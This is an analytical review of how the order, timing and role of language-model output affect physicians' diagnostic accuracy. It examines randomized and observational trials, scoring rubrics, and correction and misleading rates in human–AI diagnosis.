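# Sequencing and interface design of physician–language model collaboration in diagnosis

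## Three design choices and how their effects are measured

In physician–language model collaboration, a physician diagnoses a patient with help from a large language model, a program that generates text from written input. The model takes in a description of the case and produces possible diagnoses, the evidence for them and tests to order. The physician makes the decision. Researchers mostly study this collaboration with vignettes, which are written patient cases that test diagnosis under controlled conditions. They usually ask for a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the patient's findings. The result depends on the skill of both the physician and the model, and on three design choices: which of them answers first, when the model's output appears, and whether the model supplies its own list or examines the physician's.

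Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested physicians on six vignettes and made one public. The Star's *AI chatbots defeated doctors at diagnosing illness* (2024) describes the patient as a 76-year-old man with severe pain in his low back, buttocks and calves when he walks. The pain began a few days after a balloon angioplasty, a procedure that widens a coronary artery. He received the blood thinner heparin for 48 hours after the procedure, and he now feels feverish and tired. The correct diagnosis is cholesterol embolism, in which fragments of cholesterol plaque break off an artery wall and lodge in smaller vessels. Its most common signs are acute kidney injury and an excess of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, according to the case report *50-year-old man • foot pain • “purple” toe • history of smoking • Dx?* (2020). But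 buttock and calf pain on walking is also typical of narrowed leg arteries, and back pain after heparin can mean internal bleeding.

Suppose the physician's own first thought is narrowed leg arteries. In a model-first order, she reads the model's list before writing anything, so she reviews the laboratory results with the model's leading diagnosis already in mind, whether it is right or wrong. In a clinician-first order, she records "narrowed leg arteries", then sees the model's list and may revise her answer. Under concurrent use, the list is shown beside the case, and she can consult it at any point while she reasons.

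The designer must also decide whether the list appears by default or on request. A physician who feels sure the diagnosis is narrowed leg arteries has little reason to request the list. A default display shows it to her anyway, including when she is right and the model is wrong.

Finally, the model can answer or critique. An answer is its own list of diagnoses, perhaps with cholesterol embolism at the top. A critique assesses the physician's diagnosis. It might be that the pain started within days of a catheter procedure, whereas leg arteries usually narrow over years, and that narrowing does not explain the fever. She may still have to find the right disease herself. The three choices are not fully independent, because the physician must commit to a diagnosis before the model can critique it.

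### Anchoring, premature closure and automation bias

These arrangements matter because a physician can go wrong with the same patient in several ways. One is anchoring, in which an answer the physician has already seen or given pulls a later judgment toward it. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a 2025 review, gives the example of a clinician who first takes an aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, for a heart attack and fails to adjust when conflicting data come in. With the 76-year-old, an anchored physician becomes less certain after reading the abnormal kidney results, but she moves cholesterol embolism up only to third place when the findings warrant first.

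*Transforming clinical reasoning* defines premature closure as ending an insufficient search because a plausible explanation has been found. Here the physician writes "narrowed leg arteries" and skims the laboratory page, or never orders an eosinophil count. This differs from anchoring, in which the physician considers the new evidence but gives it too little weight.

In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to observe premature closure directly by timing how long students spent reading. They gave 58 fourth-year medical students 12 vignettes, some of which contained a conspicuous but misleading detail, such as an old prostate cancer in a man who actually had cirrhosis of the liver. When the detail came at the start, mean accuracy fell from 0.27 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the students read faster, at 0.44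 seconds per word instead of 0.49. When it came at the end, accuracy fell to 0.17 and reading time did not change significantly. Al Essa and colleagues conclude that premature closure is a consequence of the confidence people place in an early, biased hypothesis, rather than a bias itself. They concede that the students might also have read faster because they were only trying to confirm what they already believed. They had also told the students to work quickly and that first impressions are often correct, which may have enlarged the effect.

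Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without the scrutiny the evidence warrants. It can take two forms, which *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* calls errors of commission and omission. A physician commits an error of commission if she adopts the model's top diagnosis of internal bleeding without looking at the blood count, and an error of omission if she never considers cholesterol embolism because it isn't on the model's list.

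A model's answer can also act as an anchor. A physician may check the blood count, see that it is evidence against bleeding, and still rank bleeding as the most likely diagnosis. That physician has scrutinized the advice but adjusted too little. All these errors can lead to the same wrong diagnosis, so researchers who collect only final answers cannot tell them apart. They need reading times, test orders or a record of what the physician believed before seeing the advice.

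### Why design became a question

Early evidence made the benefit of a model look fairly straightforward. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2023) found that the first ten entries of clinicians' lists included the correct diagnosis in 51.7% of cases with help from the team's model, 44.4% with search tools, and 36.1% with neither.

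The trial by Goh and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear benefit from giving physicians a chatbot. In late 2023 they randomized 50 US physicians, 26 of them attendings (fully trained) and 24 residents (still in specialty training). Half could use ChatGPT Plus, running GPT-4, in addition to conventional resources such as medical reference sites and Google, while the other half had only the conventional resources. Everyone had one hour for up to six vignettes. The median score per case was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The researchers also ran the vignettes through GPT-4 alone three times. Its median score was 92%, and in the statistical model it scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without the chatbot (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

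*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the interval rules out a large benefit from giving physicians the chatbot but not a modest one. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* points out that the comparison with the model alone was exploratory. The conditions were also not fully equivalent. When working alone, GPT-4 received the whole vignette, the questions and a prompt that the researchers had refined beforehand, whereas the physicians had no training in prompting, and 14 of the 50 had used a language model once at most. Still, the physicians' scores barely changed even though they had access to a tool that scored far higher than they did. Possible explanations include poor prompting, anchoring on a first impression, and dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted it, but *Augmentation or erosion?* stresses that the trial tested none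 of these.

Goh and colleagues' trial could not have tested the effects of order, timing or the model's role, because the researchers deliberately let each participant decide how to use the model, as a hospital that simply provides a chatbot would. A physician could paste in the entire case before thinking about it, or write an answer first and then ask for a single fact. Goh and colleagues called for better human–computer interaction and suggested, as one possibility, a chatbot that points out findings that do not fit the differential. Everett, Bunning and colleagues responded with a trial comparing model-first and clinician-first orders, reported in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*.

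Later work gives reason to study design but does not establish that design was the cause. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 simulation study, concludes from its own results and earlier trials that clinical value may depend on how output enters the physician's reasoning as well as on the model's ability. Yet GPT-4 did help in a trial of 92 physicians who worked on management vignettes, in which they decided what to do for the patient. Scores rose by 6.5 points, and each case took about two minutes longer. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* warns that the task, the available information or the scoring could explain the contrast. The gap between assisted physicians and the model alone is not limited to one trial. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, a meta-analysis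 by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), found that clinicians with a model did not always outperform the model alone.

### What the scores count

The 76% and 74% in the 2024 trial are not shares of patients whom physicians diagnosed correctly. They are average marks on a grid. For each vignette the physician named three candidate diagnoses, gave the findings for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps, such as tests. Two graders, who did not know which group an answer came from, marked the grid. Everett and colleagues reused the vignettes and the scheme, which has 19 points:

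| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses, 1 point each | 3 |
| Findings that support each diagnosis, up to 2 points each | 6 |
| Findings that oppose each diagnosis, up to 2 points each | 6 |
| Final diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps | 2 |

Goh and colleagues adopted this rubric because accuracy alone shows little of how a physician reasons. It captures much that a right-or-wrong mark would miss, but its weights have odd consequences. For the 76-year-old, a physician could list narrowed leg arteries, cholesterol embolism and internal bleeding, argue each flawlessly, propose the right tests and then pick a wrong final diagnosis. She would still earn 17 of 19 points, or 89%, with no credit for that diagnosis. A colleague who writes only the correct diagnosis, cholesterol embolism, and the right tests earns 5 points, or 26%. Everett and colleagues report this rubric score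 as "diagnostic accuracy".

On this scale, the trial's differences of two and 16 percentage points are about four-tenths of a rubric point and three rubric points per case. Graders gave zero for an empty field and the physicians had limited time, so part of GPT-4's lead may have come from filling in the grid more completely. On the final diagnosis alone, physicians with the chatbot had 1.4 times the odds of a better grade, but the confidence interval of 0.7 to 2.8 is compatible with both harm and a sizable benefit. Only the final diagnosis had a fixed answer key, and graders used their own judgment for the rest. Their agreement in the 2024 trial was substantial but not close to perfect (a weighted kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement).

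Other studies check whether the correct diagnosis appears in the list. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is listed first, and top-k accuracy is the share in which it appears among the first k entries; McDuff and colleagues used k = 10. The choice of measure can change the score substantially. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that in a 2026 *Science* study of 143 difficult published cases, OpenAI's model o1 listed the correct diagnosis first in 52% of cases and anywhere in its differential in 78.3%. Counting near misses raised the figure to 97.9%.

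Under top-1 accuracy, a physician who ranks cholesterol embolism second and orders the test that would reveal it is scored as wrong. Top-k accuracy can count the diagnosis as correct even if the physician ranks it tenth and treats the patient for something else, and it favors longer lists. Neither measure accounts for the reasons for a diagnosis or the seriousness of a missed one. Readers also need to check that both groups in a comparison are scored on the same number of diagnoses. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 radiology experiment, reported top-5 accuracy as the main result for physicians who received a differential from a model. Even by this more lenient measure, they did not clearly outperform the control group (a difference of 2.5 points, 95% confidence interval −4.0 to 9.0). Their top-1 accuracy was 65%.

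### When assistance helps on balance

An average of any score can hide harm. If a model's output leads ten physicians to the right answer and nine others away from it, the average reflects only a net gain of one correct diagnosis. Two rates measure these changes separately. The correction rate, c, is the share of initially wrong diagnoses that become right after the physician sees the model's output. The misleading rate, m, is the share of initially right diagnoses that become wrong.

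Let p be the physician's unaided accuracy. She starts out right in a share p of cases and stays right in 1 − m of those. She starts out wrong in the remaining 1 − p and ends up right in c of those. Her assisted accuracy is therefore

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)c.

Subtracting p gives the net effect, (1 − p)c − pm, so assistance raises accuracy only when it corrects more cases than it spoils.

In 100 cases, a physician with p = 0.60, c = 0.45 and m = 0.10 starts with 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones. After seeing the model's output, she corrects 18 of the wrong answers and abandons 6 of the right ones, which raises her accuracy by 12 points to 0.72. A stronger physician with p = 0.80, the same correction rate and m = 0.15 starts with 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. She corrects 9 of the wrong answers but abandons 12 of the right ones, so her accuracy falls by 3 points to 0.77, even though she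 abandons right answers at one third the rate at which she corrects wrong ones.

The break-even point is p = c/(c + m). With c = 0.45 and m = 0.15, that is 0.75, and physicians who start out more accurate than that become less accurate. With m = 0.10, it is about 0.82, so the stronger physician would have gained a single point. Keeping m low matters more for more accurate physicians. Consistent with this arithmetic, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a study of real admission records, reports that model-generated differentials helped less-experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased output markedly reduced the gain.

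Two recent studies report the counts needed for the formula. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them a model's answer with its cited sources and let them revise. Of 736 decisions, 498 were right both times, 110 went from wrong to right, 23 went from right to wrong, and 105 stayed wrong. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports 1,680 paired diagnoses, of which 808 were right both times, 435 went from wrong to right, none went from right to wrong, and 437 stayed wrong.

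| | p | c | m | Assisted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, weaker physician | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Illustration, stronger physician | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| Chanda and colleagues | 0.708 | 0.512 | 0.044 | 0.826 |
| *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* | 0.481 | 0.499 | 0 | 0.740 |

The correction rate depends on the denominator. The orthopedic study reports a rate of 25.9%, calculated from all 1,680 attempts, but the rate is 49.9% among the 872 attempts that were initially wrong.

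The misleading rate can be low even when physicians often yield to bad advice. In the dermatology study it was low mainly because the model was wrong on only 48 of the 521 decisions that physicians had first got right. Physicians gave up the right answer on 17 of those 48 (35%). (By subtraction, the other six reversals happened although the model's answer was correct.) With a weaker model or harder cases, physicians who yielded as readily would lose more correct answers. Interface design mainly affects how readily physicians yield to wrong advice and how readily they accept correct advice. In this study they accepted correct advice in 64% of the cases where they had been wrong and the model right. The order of answers can also change the advice itself, because the model may adopt diagnoses or tests that the clinician mentioned, an effect called content steering.

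*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. It defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Twenty of the experiments used a protocol with successive steps, and 20 recruited novices rather than experts in the task. Measuring c and m requires a recorded first answer, which clinician-first trials provide. In model-first or concurrent designs, researchers don't know what each physician would have answered alone, so they can only compare group averages. Recording a first answer may also change how physicians treat the advice that follows, so rates from clinician-first trials may not hold for physicians who don't record one.

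## Which party answers first in trials with language models

Two studies have compared different orders in which physicians and a language model answer. Everett and colleagues randomized physicians to a model-first or a clinician-first order, using the six vignettes from Goh and colleagues' trial. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, compared a clinician-first order with concurrent use on 82 difficult endocrinology cases. In both studies, physicians with the model scored higher than physicians without it, and the order made no clear difference to overall accuracy. Huang and colleagues also found that physicians who committed to a diagnosis first ended up closer to the model, the opposite of what simple anchoring predicts.

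### The two orders step by step

Everett and colleagues used one version of GPT-4 for both orders, customized with a system prompt and without retraining. The prompt, which the model receives before the user's text, instructed it to analyze the case independently, compare its analysis with the physician's, criticize both and invite discussion. The physicians joined remote sessions of up to five people, where a facilitator showed them how to copy a vignette into the chat. They were also told that the output could contain errors and that they should challenge it. They opened a new chat for each case so that the model's input never included an earlier one. In both orders, they filled in the form used in the 2024 trial.

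Under the model-first order, a physician given the case of the 76-year-old man with leg pain pastes the whole vignette into the chat before she writes anything. GPT-4 returns five diagnoses, ranked by likelihood, with the evidence for and against them, and seven next steps. Everett and colleagues asked for more items than the form has room for to broaden the physician's thinking. She can question the model and have it compare her own view with its list. Then she fills in the form once.

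In the clinician-first order, the clinician completes the entire form without the model, though she can consult PubMed, Google or the medical reference site UpToDate. She then pastes the vignette and her answers into the chat together. GPT-4 returns its own analysis, followed immediately by a comparison with hers. She can discuss the case with the model before deciding whether to keep or change her answers.

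The comparison is presented in a synthesis view, a table with one row for each candidate diagnosis. Each row marks whether the physician, the model or both proposed the diagnosis, and gives a short critique listing the findings that support it and those that conflict with it. For the 76-year-old, the row for narrowed leg arteries might show that only the physician proposed it and list the fever as a conflicting finding. Without the table, the physician would have to compare the two lists herself and could overlook a disagreement. Because the table adds a critique to the model's own answer, the trial cannot separate the effects of the two. GPT-4 omitted the synthesis in 10% of clinician-first cases, despite being prompted to include it.

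The model-first arm enforced its order only loosely. Stanford University's *Diagnostic Reasoning With Customized GPT-4 Model*, the trial's registry entry, describes physicians in this arm as "encouraged to immediately use" the customized GPT-4. A physician could still form a diagnosis while reading the vignette, before copying the case into the chat, and could go back and forth between the case and the output once it appeared. The arm probably resembled concurrent use as much as a strict model-first order.

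| | Model-first order | Clinician-first order |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 27 | 43 |
| Completed cases | 108 | 146 |
| Physician's first step | Paste the vignette into the chat | Complete the form with conventional resources |
| What the model receives | The vignette | The vignette and the physician's answers |
| Synthesis view | Optional | Automatic |
| Mean score | 85% | 75% at first, 82% after the model's output |
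| Mean time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

### Scores, revisions and times

The analysis covered 70 physicians, 39 of them residents and 31 attendings, who completed 254 cases. Nearly all practiced internal medicine. On the 19-point rubric, they averaged 85% in the model-first order, 82% in the clinician-first order, and 75% with conventional resources alone. Both improvements over conventional resources were statistically significant, at 9.9 percentage points for the model-first order (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15) and 6.8 for the clinician-first order (4.0 to 9.6). Much of the benefit came from fewer very low scores.

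After adjustment for differences between cases and between physicians, scores were 3.0 points higher in the model-first order than in the clinician-first order (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), a difference of a little over half a rubric point per case. The interval runs from a slight advantage for the clinician-first order to a sizable one for the model-first order.

The difference was larger on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which together carry 4 of the 19 points. Everett and colleagues call these the clinically actionable decisions. Model-first physicians scored 8.9 percentage points higher on them (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16), or about 0.36 of a point per case. The two orders differed by only 0.4 percentage points on the findings for and against each diagnosis, so almost all of the overall gap came from the final diagnosis and next steps.

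This result is weaker than it looks. For the overall score, Everett and colleagues used a statistical model that accounts for differences in vignette difficulty and physician skill. For the subscore they used a t-test, which in its ordinary form treats every case as independent. But each physician contributed three or four cases on average, and a strong physician tends to do well on all of them, so the test probably overstates how much information the trial contains. Stanford University's registry entry lists the total score as the primary outcome and does not include this subscore among the secondary outcomes, although the paper does. The researchers also tested several other outcomes, and with that many comparisons a p-value of 0.026 could easily arise by chance.

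Everett and colleagues hypothesize that physicians find the model's conclusions more persuasive when they see them before completing their own assessment, which could explain the advantage if it is real. On these vignettes, GPT-4 alone scored higher than unaided physicians, so anything that drew physicians toward its answers would tend to raise their scores. With a model that is wrong more often, the same influence could lower their scores.

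Model-first physicians did not accept everything GPT-4 wrote. One noticed that it had described a patient as having a fever when the patient had only reported feeling feverish and had a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F. When the physician pointed out the mistake, GPT-4's reply acknowledged it. Everett and colleagues did not measure how often physicians in either arm caught such errors.

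In the clinician-first arm, scores on the four actionable points rose between physicians' first and final answers in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. (These total 147, one more than the 146 cases in the arm, and Everett and colleagues do not explain the extra case.) The score rose by two points or more in 29 of the 52 improved cases, but fell by more than one point in only one of the 12 that worsened. Physicians gained 102 points and lost 13, a net gain of about 0.6 of a point per case, which is consistent with the reported average improvement of 14.9 percentage points.

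The 52 cases that improved are 36% of the total, but about three in five of the roughly 85 that could improve, since 61 already had full marks. A case can gain a point for a better next step while the final diagnosis stays wrong, so these shares do not measure how often the model corrected or misled physicians on the diagnosis. No group reviewed its answers without the model, so part of the gain may come from taking a second look. Physicians' impressions would not have revealed the falls in score, since 96% or 97% in each arm agreed that seeing the model's recommendations had increased their confidence in their differential.

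Clinician-first cases took 57 seconds longer on average than model-first cases, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Six physicians, all in the clinician-first arm, did not always follow the instructions. Some pasted in the vignette without their own answers. When Everett and colleagues excluded all cases from these six, the clinician-first average rose to 723 seconds, 92 more than the model-first average (p = 0.016). They decided on this analysis after the fact, and it removes physicians from only one arm, so the two groups may no longer be comparable.

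Clinician-first physicians also conversed with the model less. Fourteen of the 43 entered nothing beyond the required material, compared with 3 of the 27 model-first physicians. All 14 still changed an answer after reading the output.

For GPT-4 working alone, Everett and colleagues report 90% in the abstract and an average of 87% in the results section. The 90% is probably a rounded median, since the discussion gives a median of 89.5%. The physicians' figures are means, so 87% is the right figure to compare them with. GPT-4 alone was two percentage points ahead of the model-first physicians (85%) and five ahead of the clinician-first physicians (82%).

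The figure for the model alone comes from only 30 responses, five for each vignette, drawn at random from the model-first chats. The graders counted the first three of the model's seven suggested next steps as its answer, although the prompt did not specify that the best ones should come first. The researchers found no significant difference between GPT-4 alone and the physicians who used it, but 30 responses are too few to show that they performed equally well.

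### How well the trial isolates the effect of order

Everett and colleagues planned for 225 cases, enough for a better than 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the orders. They would usually have missed a true difference of 3 points. Judging by the width of the confidence interval, a trial would need about five times as many physicians and cases to detect 3 points with 80% probability. The result makes a 10-point difference unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller one that would still matter.

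Even that calculation is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers assigned whole sessions of up to five people to an order instead of assigning physicians individually. This helps explain why one arm had 43 physicians and the other had 27. The 27 model-first physicians could have come from as few as six sessions, so one unusually strong or distracted group could shift the arm's average. The statistical model had no term for sessions, and the researchers had calculated the trial's power by case.

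The arms were similar in specialty and level of training, but a larger share of the model-first physicians came from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston (15 of 27, compared with 15 of 43 clinician-first physicians). Model-first physicians were also less likely to use generative AI weekly (33% against 42%).

The 75% for conventional resources is the average for the clinician-first arm's initial answers, not for a third group. The rise from 75% to 82% therefore tracks the same physicians on the same cases. The 85% comes from different physicians, those in the model-first arm, and if they were stronger to begin with, that would account for part of their lead.

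The physicians who supplied the baseline had also watched a demonstration of the workflow, and they may have put less effort into a first answer they expected to revise. The 2024 trial somewhat eases this concern, because its control group had no second chance to answer and had a median score of 74% on the same vignettes.

A more basic problem is that the arms differed in more than order. The synthesis view appeared automatically for clinician-first physicians but was optional for the others, and the researchers did not compare physicians who saw it with those who did not. Clinician-first physicians had also spent time with reference sites before they saw any model output. The model's supposedly independent list also overlapped more with the physician's when it had received her answers. These effects could cancel out. If answering first lowered physicians' scores by three points and the automatic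 synthesis view raised them by three, the arms would tie even though both mattered. To separate these two effects, researchers would need at least four groups, testing each order with and without the automatic view.

GPT-4 also gave different physicians different diagnoses for the same vignette. Physicians in the same arm were therefore not all responding to the same advice, which makes an effect of order harder to detect.

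The comparison with the 2024 trial has similar problems. In that trial, access to an ordinary chatbot raised scores by only 2 points. Everett and colleagues argue that the larger gains in their own trial come from tailoring the model for collaboration, because unaided physicians scored about the same in both trials, as did the model alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the preprint of the same trial, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) wrote more cautiously of "potential gains from tailoring AI systems."

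The cautious wording fits the evidence better because no group in the new trial used the ordinary chatbot. The facilitator showed every physician how to paste in the whole case, which alone may have corrected the poor prompting that researchers suspected in 2024. The participants also had more experience with generative AI; Everett and colleagues report that 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

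The published paper describes the trial as exploratory and its findings as a source of hypotheses. The trial tested an older model on six written cases that gave physicians the history, examination and laboratory results. With real patients, physicians would have to collect this information themselves, and whether they or the model answered first would also affect which questions they asked and which tests they ordered.

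### Serial and concurrent use of PULSE

Huang and colleagues tested a more elaborate system, PULSE, on harder cases. For each case, a language model trained further on medical material drafts lists of possible diagnoses in eight separate rounds, merges them and keeps the ten strongest candidates. The system then retrieves up to 20 PubMed abstracts per candidate, summarizes the findings that bear on the patient, and produces a final ranking.

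Huang and colleagues grouped the 82 cases, all from real patients with endocrine disorders, by how rare the disease is. The rarest group covered diseases that affect fewer than one person in 100,000. Every participant gave one primary diagnosis and three alternatives, so the results are top-1 and top-4 accuracies. GPT-5.1 judged whether each answer matched the reference diagnosis.

Five junior specialists first diagnosed all the cases alone, then reviewed PULSE's output for each case and gave a second diagnosis. Huang and colleagues call this serial collaboration. A separate group of three junior specialists and three residents received PULSE's output together with each case.

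| | Number | Top-1 accuracy | Top-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE alone | – | 57.3% | 79.3% |
| Senior specialist, unaided | 1 | 65.9% | 82.9% |
| Junior specialists, unaided | 5 | 34.6% | 57.6% |
| Residents, unaided | 5 | 23.4% | 30.7% |
| Junior specialists, serial use | 5 | 47.6–56.1% | 67.1–75.6% |
| Junior specialists, concurrent use | 3 | 45.1–59.8% | not stated |
| Residents, concurrent use | 3 | 48.8–62.2% | 72.0–75.6% |

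Among junior specialists, serial and concurrent use gave similar top-1 accuracy, though individual scores ranged both lower and higher with concurrent use. All five serial users scored below PULSE's 57.3%, while at least one specialist and one resident with concurrent access scored above it. The most accurate concurrent user, a resident, was right in 51 cases and PULSE in 47, but a difference that small for one person could easily be luck.

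The residents' results look the most impressive. Even the least accurate resident who used PULSE concurrently had more than twice the average accuracy of the unaided residents, although the two groups were made up of different people. High accuracy alone does not show that anyone reasoned better, because a resident who copied PULSE's first diagnosis every time would have scored 57.3%. PULSE did supply diagnoses that trainees systematically missed, such as Liddle syndrome (a rare inherited cause of high blood pressure) and thyroid lymphoma.

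In their second round, the five serial specialists corrected 35.4% to 47.2% of their initially wrong diagnoses. The rate was 51% in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues.

Huang and colleagues plot the misleading rates without stating them, but the accuracy identity gives a rough value. The five specialists began with 142 right answers out of 410. If their correction rates and final accuracies averaged around the middle of the reported ranges, they corrected about 111 wrong answers and finished with about 212 right ones. They would then have abandoned about 40 of the original 142, a misleading rate of a little over a quarter. The reported ranges allow a rate anywhere from about 5% to about 50%.

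A rate of a quarter would be far above the 4% in the dermatology study. The main reason would be that PULSE gave physicians more wrong advice to follow, since its first diagnosis was wrong in 35 of the 82 cases. Many of its errors were also plausible, and a physician may find such errors hard to reject because much of the diagnosis fits the patient. PULSE tended to choose a rarer or more complicated condition than the evidence supported, such as the severe homozygous form of an inherited cholesterol disorder when the patient had the ordinary form. It also tended to diagnose cancer when a case included an alarming finding.

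### Why committing first brought physicians closer to the model

To measure how closely each physician's results tracked PULSE's, Huang and colleagues used the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. The figures they report fit a calculation based on whether each party was right or wrong in each case. Let R be the number of cases in which both were right, W the number in which both were wrong, H the number in which only the human was right, and A the number in which only the AI was right. Then

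φ = (RW − HA) / √[(R + H)(A + W)(R + A)(H + W)].

A value of 1 means that the physician and PULSE were right in exactly the same cases, and 0 means that whether one was right was unrelated to whether the other was. A case in which both were wrong counts as agreement even if they named different diseases.

For top-1 diagnoses, phi was between 0.72 and 0.88 for the five serial specialists, between 0.29 and 0.60 for the three specialists with concurrent access, and between 0.39 and 0.75 for the three residents. Two sets of counts that fit the reported figures illustrate the difference between the two specialist groups. In the first, a serial specialist with a phi of 0.88 and an accuracy of 51% was right in 42 of the 47 cases that PULSE got right and in none of the 35 that it got wrong. In the second, a concurrent specialist with a phi of 0.29 and an accuracy of 45% was right in 27 of the 47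 cases that PULSE got right and in 10 of the 35 that it got wrong.

In the 35 cases that PULSE got wrong, each serial specialist ended up right in at most 3, while concurrent users were right in 3 to 14. In the 47 cases that PULSE got right, serial specialists still missed 4 to 10 and concurrent users missed 6 to 20. Concurrent users therefore avoided more of PULSE's mistakes but made less use of its correct answers, which is why the two groups had similar average accuracy.

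Simple anchoring predicts the opposite, that a physician who sees PULSE's answer along with the case will stay near it, while one who has already committed to a diagnosis will stay near her own. Huang and colleagues suggest that late output strongly promotes convergence, whereas physicians who have it from the start treat it as one more source of information. They also write that physicians were especially susceptible to early wrong suggestions, but their own counts suggest the opposite, since it was the serial specialists who were almost never right when PULSE was wrong.

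The task itself may have produced some of the convergence. In the second round, a specialist has already read the case and the only new material is PULSE's output, so if she changes her mind, she will most likely move toward that output. A concurrent user is reading the whole case for the first time and may only glance at the output.

The evidence PULSE gathers could add to the effect if physicians saw it and had time to study it. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians who were initially wrong adopted 77% of the model's correct answers when those answers had a supporting citation and 34% when they did not. But physicians who were initially right resisted 92% of its wrong answers without a citation and only 35% with one. Huang and colleagues did not test whether PULSE's use of the literature influenced physicians in the same way.

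Order may also have had nothing to do with the difference. Huang and colleagues did not randomize physicians to the two workflows, and the groups contained different people. The six concurrent users apparently have no unaided results. A specialist who is skilled at the cases that are hard for PULSE, or who distrusts such systems, would have a low phi under any workflow. Among the five junior specialists whose unaided results are known, top-1 accuracy ranged from 14.6% to 46.3%, so another three could have produced quite different figures.

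The serial group also had the advantage of seeing every case twice, and nobody made a second diagnosis without PULSE's help. Huang and colleagues do not state how long the specialists waited between rounds. This interval varies widely in similar studies. The clinicians in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) returned to the same 110 rare-disease cases after two weeks. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, physicians completed both rounds on the same day and could not look anything up in between. A long wait gives physicians time to forget their first answers, but also time to learn about the diseases. After a short wait, they remember what they wrote and may be reluctant to change it.

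Repetition could explain part of the serial group's gain in accuracy. It explains the group's closeness to PULSE less well, because a second reading alone should not cause specialists to abandon many correct diagnoses.

The two studies' results are hard to combine. Both studies compared roughly the same two arrangements, since Everett and colleagues' model-first arm was in effect close to concurrent use. In the Everett trial, physicians who saw the model's output early did somewhat better on the final decisions. They may have followed a strong model more closely, but Everett and colleagues did not report how often physicians' final answers matched the model's. In the PULSE study, specialists who saw the output early followed the model less. The models also differed greatly in how often they were right on their cases, and only the Everett trial had a synthesis view.

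## Whether committing first protects against wrong advice

A design that makes the physician record a diagnosis before she sees the model's is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes the user think before accepting advice. Its advocates mainly hope to limit the harm that wrong advice does. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, lay out the reasoning, which has two premises and a conclusion:

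- Forming an independent judgment makes the physician process the evidence. She interprets the data, develops hypotheses and looks for findings that bear on them.
- Advice that arrives afterward updates this judgment instead of anchoring it.
- Wrong advice therefore does less harm, since she already has grounds for rejecting it.

Suppose the physician treating the 76-year-old man with leg pain has written down cholesterol embolism because his kidney results are abnormal. If the model then ranks internal bleeding first, she can ask whether bleeding explains the kidney results. If she had read the model's list first, she might have gone straight to the blood count and given the kidney results little thought.

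Either premise can fail. A physician who knows that advice is coming may write down the first diagnosis that occurs to her. She may also anchor on her own answer and dismiss good advice along with bad. Or she may defer to the advice anyway, as the specialists who committed first and then saw PULSE's output seem to have done.

Psychologists studied the order of advice and judgment well before clinical AI. In *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, Sniezek and Buckley (1995) had advisors recommend answers to a "judge", who made the final choice. They compared judges who received the recommendations before choosing with judges who first made their own choice. Experiments with AI advice make the same basic comparison, with a machine in place of the advisors.

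### Radiologists who recorded a provisional reading

Early experiments on when to show people AI advice mostly recruited laypeople, and their results conflict. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) cite one experiment in which recording a provisional prediction slightly improved accuracy, one in which it made no difference, and one by Buçinca and colleagues in which it reduced reliance on wrong advice. To see how experts would behave on a task from their own work, Fogliato's team recruited 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company.

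Each radiologist read 40 X-rays of dogs and marked 33 possible findings as present or absent on every image, for a total of 1,320 judgments per person. The AI averaged the estimates of eight image-recognition networks. It displayed a confidence level for each finding and flagged those at 60% or above with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the image (concurrent use). The other eight worked in a clinician-first order. They completed their reading, clicked a button to reveal the output, and could then revise their answers. Fogliato and colleagues built the answer key by counting a finding as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had labeled the image earlier had seen it. They chose many of the images because those radiologists had disagreed on them.

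| | Concurrent use | Clinician-first order |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 11 | 8 |
| Final answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
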